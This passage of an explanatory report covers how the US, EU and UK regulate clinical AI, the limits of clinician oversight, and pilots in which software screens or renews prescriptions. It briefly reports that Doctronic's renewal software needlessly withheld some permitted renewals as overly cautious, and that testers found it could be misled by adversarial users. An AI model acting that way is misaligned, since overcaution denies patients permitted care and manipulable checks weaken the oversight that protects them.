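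A second pair of examples shows that exemption can depend on which documents the maker provides. FDA considers a ranked list of cancer drugs exempt if the maker provides the full reports of the underlying studies and identifies those that best match the patient. It considers a ranked list of depression treatments a device when the maker does neither. Few doctors will read full study reports during an appointment, but a hospital pharmacist or an outside researcher could use them to find an error that affects many patients.

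### What certified health records must disclose

Hospitals have had another source of information about software that FDA does not review. In January 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services published the HTI-1 rule, which covers electronic health record systems that developers submit for federal certification. Since January 2025, certified systems with predictive models have had to give users access to 31 items of information about each model, including its purpose, uses to avoid, inputs, training data, tests of validity and fairness, and update schedule. Developers also have to describe publicly how they manage the risks of the models they supply.

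HTI-1 applies whether or not a model is a medical device, but it sets no minimum accuracy, so a developer can comply by disclosing poor results. A developer of health record software must fill in the required information about a model it supplies itself. For another company's model, it only has to let users record and view that information.

In the cases described earlier, a hospital that read a full disclosure entry for the care-management score would have seen that it predicted cost, and one that read an entry for the first Epic sepsis model could have asked about its use of antibiotics as an input. Neither entry would have shown how the model performed on the hospital's own patients.

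The rule was still in force at the start of 2026, but in December 2025 the department had proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove the requirements for these disclosures, often called model cards, to reduce the burden on developers. Developers must comply until a final rule repeals the requirements. A repeal would not affect FDA's fourth criterion, so a maker that wants the exemption would still have to reveal the basis of its software's recommendations. But it would weaken the federal nondiscrimination rule in practice, because model cards are the easiest place for a hospital to find out whether a tool uses race, sex or age.

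### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. A medical product that contains AI is high-risk if it needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that the product meets EU law. The EU's medical device rules generally require this assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The kidney treatment list, which avoids device review in the United States, would probably need a third-party assessment in the EU if it used AI.

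Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The maker can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the hospital to take. Either way, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
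- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These abilities must be proportionate to the risks and the system's degree of autonomy. Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each output before it takes effect. A system that adjusts a drug dose every few minutes could comply if staff can watch it, recognise abnormal behaviour and stop it. This matters to the argument for letting the better predictor decide, because a hospital can comply without having doctors second-guess every accurate recommendation.

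Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. A hospital must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents.

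The word "authority" in Article 26 would matter in a dispute like the one over nH Predict. If an insurer disciplined nurses for departing from a projection, as the patients allege, the nurses would hardly have the authority to override it. The article does not mention time, but a regulator could reasonably treat protected time as part of the necessary support.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This is closer to accountability than to interpretability, because the hospital has to explain what it did with the output, and a ranking of the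 model's inputs would not be enough.

But the right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes emergency patient triage, decisions by public authorities on eligibility for health care services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but not medical devices in general. A patient whose doctor relied on software to rule out melanoma would therefore usually have no such right, even though the software was high-risk. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them has the same limit.

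The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules.

| Provision | Who must act | Does it cover medical devices? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, oversight by design | Maker | Yes, if they are high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26, competent overseers, monitoring and logs | Hospital or other deployer | Yes, if they are high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
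| Article 26, telling people about the system | Hospital or other deployer | Only for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86, explanation of a decision | Hospital or other deployer | Only for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR Article 22, automated decisions | Organisation responsible for the decision | Yes, if the decision is solely automated | Since May 2018 |

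The rules take effect for medical devices on 2 August 2028. The earlier date, in December 2027, applies to Annex III uses, which also start to count as high-risk under Article 86 on that date. A triage product might be both a medical device and an Annex III system, so its maker would be safer preparing for the earlier date. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

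In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act, where Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly. Similar duties could then apply only through the medical device rules. Manufacturers dislike having to satisfy two overlapping laws, and merging the procedures would not by itself weaken oversight. The effect would depend on how much of Article 14 the device rules adopted.

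### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Automated decisions based on health data need suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

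In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a possible loophole in the word "solely", which an organisation might use by having an employee approve every output. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company gave only general information and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

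The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the lender's final step had counted as the decision, the woman would have had to seek an explanation from the lender, which couldn't explain the score, rather than from the company that produced it and knew how it worked.

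In a February 2025 judgment about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, which is a form of post hoc explanation, but handing over a complex formula is not enough.

Both cases concern credit, but the reasoning could matter in medicine. If a European hospital used a score like the care-management score, a patient below the cutoff for a doctor's review could argue that no one had looked at her case and so the score had decided it. With a sepsis alert, by contrast, staff who examine eight flagged patients to find one true case are not drawing strongly on the alert when they decide whom to treat.

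How often a clinician agrees with the software is weak evidence of whether she reviews its recommendations carefully. If the software is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, a perfect reviewer accepts 950 recommendations. A reviewer who pays no attention and rejects one in twenty at random also accepts about 950, but she rejects only two or three of the 50 wrong recommendations, along with 47 or 48 correct ones. A court or regulator would have to look at the cases in which the software was wrong to tell the two reviewers apart. SCHUFA's low scores were different because a rejected applicant had almost no chance of further review by the lender.

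### Britain's National Commission

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, chaired the Commission. It heard from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

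MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports broad public support for AI in health care, on condition that safety standards are strong, human oversight is meaningful and patients know when and how AI is used. The Health Foundation, a charity, ran workshops for the Commission with 78 members of the public, whose top priority was accuracy and who considered human oversight a critical condition. Accuracy and oversight can conflict when a reviewer's changes make the results of good software less accurate. They are easier to reconcile if oversight includes monitoring and the power to withdraw a product, as well as checking each case.

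The Commission concentrated on the organisations around the clinician. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* explains that recommendations 24 to 34 concern shared responsibility. Recommendation 28 calls for contracts between makers and health care providers to state who is responsible for each risk control, and recommendation 33 calls for providers to train their staff. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission wants clearer contracts so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". It also asks the health department to bring organisations together so that patients can obtain redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

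The Commission recognised that clinicians may become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame for failures they could not prevent. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed this point in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* and agreed that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage. The cases that the first Epic sepsis model missed were such a risk.

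Other recommendations would let new models start under close supervision and tight limits, then gain fuller authorisation once they had been shown to work safely in practice. Regulators would monitor products throughout their use. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the industry association techUK, adds that the Commission wants clearer rules on when certain low-risk decision support is not a medical device. That could bring the UK closer to the American exemption, but the Commission also found that many AI products enter the lowest risk class on their makers' own declaration, and that some may need more scrutiny before use.

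The UK government confirmed on 6 October 2026 that it would take forward all 44 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). It promised new legislation and guidance for AI devices, and stronger checks once they are on the market. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists ten priorities for the next year, including risk controls, staff training and accountability, but finds no immediate change in the law. A British clinician who approves an AI recommendation today is therefore in the same legal position as before the report.

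That position is unclear. The Commission's earlier call for evidence drew 761 responses. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that 77% to 88% of respondents in each group considered the legal framework for liability insufficient or significantly flawed.

### An exemption or an extra duty

In the United States, the possibility of human review can replace a regulator's review. In the EU, human oversight is in addition to the full conformity assessment.

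The American approach gives makers a strong reason to disclose their products' inputs, data and methods, because doing so can get the products into hospitals sooner and at lower cost. This may benefit patients if the product is simple and its users know the field. For example, a kidney specialist can probably judge whether a program has applied a familiar guideline correctly, and a long official review would add little.

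If a clinician misses an error by the software, there may be no earlier check that could have caught it. The hospital may test the software, but FDA's criteria do not require it to. FDA's guidance also assumes that clinicians have enough time and training, without requiring their employers to provide either. By contrast, Article 26 of the EU AI Act makes hospitals responsible for assigning capable people to oversee the system and for supporting them.

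The European approach has drawbacks too. An outside assessment takes time and money, which may keep a small company's useful product off the market and away from patients who would have benefited from it. The assessment also cannot establish that the hospital's staff will oversee the system well.

Neither US nor EU law bans a system whose reasoning no clinician can follow. In the US, an opaque product can go through device review based on its evidence. FDA cleared UpDoc, whose insulin instructions go directly to patients. In Europe, Article 14 requires that people be able to interpret the output and stop the system, but not that they be able to follow every step of the calculation. Someone who believes the better predictor should decide can therefore make that case to regulators in both places, with trials of the kind the Pittsburgh team's neural network never had.

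### Reviewers who cannot review

Both approaches rely on a reviewer who can tell good advice from bad, but the experiments in an earlier section give reason to doubt that reviewers often can. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight of medical AI depends too heavily on individual clinicians reviewing each recommendation. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that he urges policymakers to reduce clinicians' role in oversight.

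A related objection is that the reviewer may have a duty to decide but no real influence on the decision. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, warns that a person can remain "nominally responsible for a decision" that the system has already shaped or settled. The risk increases with AI agents. If an agent orders the tests, writes the summary and drafts the referral, the doctor who approves the referral sees a case that the agent has already selected and arranged.

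FDA keeps software for urgent decisions under device review because human review is least likely to work there. It recognises that urgency worsens automation bias, which it defines as both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. This approach is reasonable but limited, because the physicians in Qazi's study made more errors when given wrong advice even though they had time, training and no emergency. Failing to act without a prompt is also hard to prevent with information about a recommendation, because the clinician never receives one.

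The EU AI Act addresses automation bias by naming it and requiring trained overseers with authority. This should help in hospitals where nobody knows who is in charge of a system or whether staff may ignore it. But Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, which does not show they can resist it. A maker could meet the requirement with an on-screen warning and a training module. Evidence that users detect a reasonable share of planted errors would be much stronger, but Article 14 does not specify such a test or a minimum score.

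In the UK, the Commission's reply is to rely less on individual clinicians and to use contracts, monitoring and staged authorisation to give other parties a duty to find errors that clinicians cannot see. Of the three replies, this one best matches the evidence on the sepsis and care-management scores, but it is also the least developed in law. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, says the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale required.

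Regulators could require makers to test the clinician and the software together before approval, with realistic workloads and some wrong recommendations. The tests would measure how often clinicians correct the software's errors, so regulators would not have to assume that they do. If clinicians corrected few errors, the maker would have to improve the design or show that the software was safe enough without clinician review. Testing would not settle who is liable when the clinician and the software together fail, which is partly a matter for product liability law.

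### Rights for patients

The rules described so far mostly give duties to makers, hospitals and clinicians. In *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* (2025), Thomas Ploug and colleagues argue that regulation based on a product's risk is not enough and that patients also need rights. A regulator can accept a risk because it is small on average or because the benefits outweigh it, but the patient who is harmed may have had no say in that decision. The rights they propose include an explanation, a second opinion and informed consent to the use of AI.

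The proposal would address the gap in Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation when they are denied a public health service but usually not when they are misdiagnosed with the help of a medical device. It would also let patients act before harm occurs, because a patient who learns of an AI diagnosis in time can ask for another examination. An explanation months later may serve only as evidence for a complaint.

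Ploug and the philosopher Søren Holm had already argued in 2020 that patients should be able to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They gave three reasons: the physician's role in helping patients act on their own values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and reasonable concerns about the technology's effects on society. In another paper that year, they described what a patient would need to know to contest a diagnosis, including how the system uses her data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how work is divided between the software and the professionals. A patient could use most of this information even if the model remained opaque.

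Letting patients refuse a better predictor may leave some with worse care. Medicine generally accepts this risk for competent adults, who can refuse an effective operation. But a right to refuse would mean little if a hospital no longer had staff who could make the diagnosis without software, and keeping such staff might take money away from other patients' care.

Second opinions are costly too, but they can expose errors as well as offer comfort. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90 of 100 patients, a doctor who has not seen its answers is correct for 80, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 26 patients. The software will be correct for 18 of these and the doctor for the other 8, so the disagreements will include 8 of the software's 10 errors.

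The benefit of a second opinion depends on what happens when the doctor and the software disagree. If a reliable further test settles every disagreement, 98 of the 100 patients get the right answer. If the doctor's opinion prevails, only 80 do, which is worse than using the software alone. Comparing the two answers will also catch fewer errors if the doctor and the software tend to make the same mistakes, or if the doctor sees the software's answer first. A right to a second opinion would therefore protect patients best if it came with an independent examination and a way to resolve disagreements.

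## Screening and prescribing with fewer clinicians or none

In many European breast screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram. A large Swedish trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers. American clinics can screen for diabetic eye disease with software whose result takes effect without any doctor looking at the image. Utah is testing software that renews prescriptions and, since October 2026, software that writes new ones for acne. Physicians check every prescription at first, then fewer if the results are good.

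### One radiologist or two

In the Swedish trial, called MASAI, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. Radiologists still decided whether to call each woman back.

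If a share h of mammograms goes to two readers, the average number of readings per mammogram falls from 2 to 1 + h, a saving of

(1 − h) / 2.

The trial cut the reading workload by 44%, which implies that h was about 12%. A program with 100,000 mammograms a year would need roughly 112,000 readings instead of 200,000, and its radiologists could spend the time saved on women who need further tests.

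*The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026. They include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found.

| | AI-supported screening | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
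| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its aim but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Even if the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case finding them led to treatment the women did not need. Later screening rounds should help show whether this happened, because finding dangerous cancers earlier ought to leave fewer to find next time.

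MASAI tested radiologists and software together on real patients, which avoids a weakness of many experiments on human review. Interval cancers usually come to light even if the radiologist noticed nothing, so they should have become more common if low scores had made single readers careless.

The trial used only one AI product in one part of Sweden, so a screening program with different equipment or less experienced readers would have to check its own results. The trial also did not test software reading mammograms alone. A program in which no one looked at low-scoring mammograms would save much more time, but it could not rely on the 80.5% figure.

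Accountability hardly changed. A woman whose cancer was missed can still complain to the same clinic about a radiologist who read her mammogram. The new decision is where to set the cutoff between mammograms read by one radiologist and those read by two, and the screening program that set it can answer for that choice.

### A retinal test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person's vision changes, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many do not get them. IDx-DR lets a primary care office screen for this damage. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software either reports more than mild disease and advises a visit to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and advises another test in a year.

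Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind the software, published the main trial with colleagues in 2018. They compared the software's results for 819 people at ten primary care sites with a specialist centre's grading of more detailed images. The software's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people tested have more than mild disease. At those rates, the software refers 87 of them and tells the other 13 to come back in a year. It also refers about 84 of the other 900. Someone referred by mistake has an unnecessary eye examination, where the specialist corrects the error, but someone whose disease is missed may not be checked again until the next test.

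A specialist who examined all 1,000 people would probably miss fewer than 13 of the 100 cases. But if only half of the people went to a specialist, even a perfect one would find about 50. Software that tests everyone during a visit to their usual clinic would find 87. A system can therefore be less accurate than the best doctor and still prevent more blindness, provided the people it refers get treated.

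In April 2018, FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first device it allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. The software analyses images, so it could not have qualified for the decision support exemption. The authorization was narrow, covering only screening for diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with it.

The company has said it accepts liability for the software's output when a clinic uses the product as labelled. Abràmoff argues that a family doctor who cannot read a retinal image should not be responsible for a diagnosis she could not check. The company's promise does not cover a clinic that receives a positive result and fails to arrange the referral.

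The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the system as LumineticsCore. In July 2026 Medicare proposed a new payment category for software-based services that would include retinal imaging AI from 2027, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

### What Utah waived for Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The *Utah Code* calls this a regulatory mitigation agreement. The Office signed one with the company Doctronic in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026.

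To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient proves her identity, photographs the label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in her health. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a patient on a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The initial list of eligible drugs had about 190 entries, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

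The waiver is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed even though it is titled a draft. The software may authorize a renewal to a pharmacist, and Utah's licensing division will not take action against this as unlawful conduct. The division will also take no action against a clinician who relies on the software if her only role is to be the named prescriber and she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The software is exempt from some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to each patient.

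The waiver binds only the licensing division. Patients keep every legal remedy against Doctronic, and federal law still applies. The Office can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason.

### How many reviews, and whether any renewal has skipped one

Doctronic's safety plan had three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician would review each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians would review every renewal afterward. From then on, they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

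Accounts differ on whether the 250-prescription threshold applies to the whole pilot or to each medication group, because the state changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the Office's approval.

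The new rule is much safer. Under the old one, 240 renewals of allergy and cholesterol drugs and 10 of blood thinners could have qualified the software to renew all three types of drug before a physician reviewed the renewals. The original list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If the state uses similar groups, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can advance.

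Accounts also differ on whether any renewal has gone out without review. State documents from April and May 2026 place the pilot in Phase One, in which a physician approves every renewal before it is sent. Origo's October report, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), describes the same requirement. So there is no good evidence that Doctronic had sent any unreviewed renewal to a pharmacy by October.

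The state's publicity probably added to the confusion. The pilot began with doctors approving every renewal, and the system was to prescribe autonomously only in later phases. But the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described an autonomous system that would be the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills.

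The agreement's initial term was due to end in October 2026. Any extension required a new decision by the Office.

### The first results

In May the state published results from the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 28%, the software did not recommend renewal. Physicians considered 69% of these decisions appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Applied to 100 requests, and assuming that the last two figures cover all 28 cases, the results look like this:

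| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (72) | 66 | 6 |
| Pass to a physician (28) | 19 | 9 |

The software and the physicians agreed in about 85 of 100 cases. But software that recommended renewal for everyone would have agreed with the physicians in about 75, so the agreement rate includes many easy cases. The six disagreements in the top row matter most for safety, because those prescriptions would have gone straight to a pharmacy in a later phase.

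When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the software recommended it. This second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it left out the cases the first physician had approved. If second physicians had also reviewed those approvals and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have considered renewal appropriate in about 86% of the cases where the software recommended it.

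The reviewers worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the physicians judged each renewal from information the software had gathered. If the software did not ask about a symptom, the physicians might not have known about it. The Office has begun an independent review.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between the software and physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the software, but the Office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

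Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. This could help the nine patients in 100 whose renewals the software needlessly delayed, but it would also move the decision threshold for everyone else. The company would need to show how many more unsafe renewals it would accept, and someone at the Office would have to approve that tradeoff.

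### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The members argued that each renewal requires a clinician to consider side effects, new drug interactions, the dose and whether the drug still works. They warned that without this review, a patient could spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

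The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician approved every renewal, several medical professionals had reviewed the plan, and the software escalated complicated cases. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle gave a similar defence in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

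That was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but it was a weaker answer to the board's wider concern, because the later phases are meant to remove the review that officials cited as the safeguard.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not her kidney function, blood pressure, new diagnoses or hospital discharge notes. The Office acknowledged that the missing records are most useful in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

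The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or give the patient a free telehealth appointment. It instead recommended that the company encourage both and record the reason if a patient declined. One argument for this milder condition was that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memo calls for current laboratory results before renewals of three anti-clotting drugs on the list, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug also on the list. For at least these four drugs, the exclusion had not removed the need for a fuller record.

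The objection changed the program but did not stop it. The state later dropped flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, and the Office and the board set up a joint working group.

### Access and cost

Supporters compare the software with the care patients receive, which is often worse than the care the board described. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to an estimate the Office cites, and all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets on a Friday may stop taking them.

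The Office's memo also describes how little review many renewals now receive. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. Utah already lets a pharmacist dispense a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. The software presents every patient with more questions than some of these clinicians ask.

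The possible benefit is large. Researchers have associated failure to take medicines as prescribed with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, which for him includes being unable to afford the drug. If the same share applied to deaths, that difficulty would account for 37,500 a year, and preventing a tenth of them would save 3,750 lives. The estimate is rough, and the 30% comes from a company with a product to sell. But a regulator who counted only the harm from wrong renewals would overlook the harm to patients who go without their medicine.

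Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a physician, and a patient without insurance might pay much more elsewhere. Pharmacists told the Office that the software was convenient when patients needed a new authorization. Patients can use it at any hour and in several languages.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that automatic renewal could lead to fewer check-ups, because physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient and check for other health problems. The state limits how many renewals a patient may have before seeing a clinician, which should reduce the number of missed check-ups. Patients who have no doctor may not be getting these check-ups anyway.

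These arguments make a strong case for running the pilot, but they do not yet show that it improves anyone's health, because the state has scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. A better test would be to randomly offer some patients the software and others the usual route, then compare missed doses, hospital visits and serious side effects.

### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

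In October 2026 the Office announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults with chronic conditions, after checking for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and signs of suicide risk. Expect Fitness will use AI to draft pelvic floor exercise plans. Licensed clinicians will review the output of both in the first phase.

The third pilot goes further than Doctronic's because Nolla Health's software can start a treatment. A patient photographs her face from five angles and enters her medical history. The software scores her acne and selects from a short list of creams and gels. It cannot select oral drugs, and it must stop or pass the case to a physician if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

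According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), an AI app that prescribes acne treatment costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines cost about $50 a month, while a typical dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300. The likely side effects of the medicines are redness, dryness and peeling. Acne is a sensible place to begin AI prescribing because a mistake would usually be much less serious than wrongly renewing a blood thinner.

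| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 400 | Physicians review every prescription afterward, each week |
| 3 | All later patients | Physicians review at least 10% each month |

The patient numbers come from HealthDay, and the requirement for two physicians comes from the state. To advance, Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement between the software and the reviewing physicians, and the software must not miss any hard stop, a rule such as the one that blocks a pregnant patient. The company must report any serious adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription in advance.

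### What the gate can detect

Suppose that none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, which is approximately

p = 3 / n.

| Patients with no event | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
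| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect record in 100 patients is therefore compatible with serious harm to about 3 in every 100. The true rate for acne creams is almost certainly far lower, but we know that from decades of experience with the drugs, not from the pilot. Doctronic's list has riskier drugs. If a problem affects one patient in 1,000, there is about a 78% chance that 250 reviewed renewals in a group would include no cases.

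Even this calculation overstates what the first stage can show about the software, because physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before anyone takes the drug. A lack of harm then shows that the software and the physicians were safe together, but it is little evidence that the software is safe by itself.

Counting missed hard stops avoids that problem, since reviewers can record a miss even if they prevent the harm. But only patients who should trigger a hard stop help measure the miss rate. If 10 of the first 100 patients should, and the software catches all 10, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. Auditors could learn more by giving the software invented patients. If it blocked all of 300 simulated pregnant patients, the highest plausible miss rate for similar cases would fall to about 1%. The state says independent auditors will stress-test the guardrails,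 and they could run these simulations then.

The 95% agreement rate is also uncertain in a small sample. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Software with a true rate of 93% would have roughly a 29% chance of passing a single test on 100 patients, and software with a true rate of 95% would have nearly a 40% chance of failing it.

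More patients would solve that problem, but agreement is still not the same as being right. Let b be the physicians' accuracy and g the rate at which the software agrees with them. The software's accuracy must lie between

b − (1 − g) and b + (1 − g).

If the physicians are right about 90% of patients and the software agrees with them 95% of the time, the software could be right about anywhere from 85% to 95% of patients. Passing the gate would not show whether it was better or worse than the physicians. Inattentive reviewers would make the gate easier to pass.

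The agreement rate also depends on how a company counts agreement. Doctronic's rate was 91% by the first physician's judgment and 97% if either physician's approval was enough. Under a 95% rule like Nolla's, the first figure would fail and the second would pass. A state can prevent this by defining agreement in advance. It could also have physicians make their own decision before they see the software's, and later check a sample against the patients' outcomes.

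Detecting rare harms would still require far more patients. Detecting a rise in serious harm from 1 to 2 per 1,000 patients would take about 23,500 patients in each of two groups, by the formula used for the Kenyan trial. No single pilot is likely to enroll that many soon, though several states could pool their results if they recorded harm in the same way.

### Whose licence, whose name

Suppose Doctronic reaches Phase Three and renews a blood thinner, without a physician seeing the request, for a woman who has started to bleed internally. She needs to know where to take her complaint, however rare such errors are.

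The prescription label carries a physician's name. The Office says in its FAQ that each prescription is issued under the licence of an overseeing physician, so there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order". It directs complaints about a practitioner's conduct to the licensing division, which could normally discipline the physician. But under Doctronic's agreement, the division will not act against a clinician whose only part in a renewal was to let it be issued under her name.

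The exemption seems to matter little in Phase One. A physician who reviews and approves a renewal does more than act as the named prescriber, so the division could probably still discipline her for a careless review. Once the software sends renewals directly, the exemption would cover more of the physicians whose names appear on them. This is somewhat fair, because disciplining a physician for a decision she never saw would make her a liability sink, but the patient then needs someone else to be accountable for the decision.

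She could complain to the Office, which can investigate, change the pilot or end it. Ending it might protect later patients, but to get compensation she would have to sue or settle. She keeps her right to sue, and companies must either carry insurance against AI-related malpractice or set aside their own funds.

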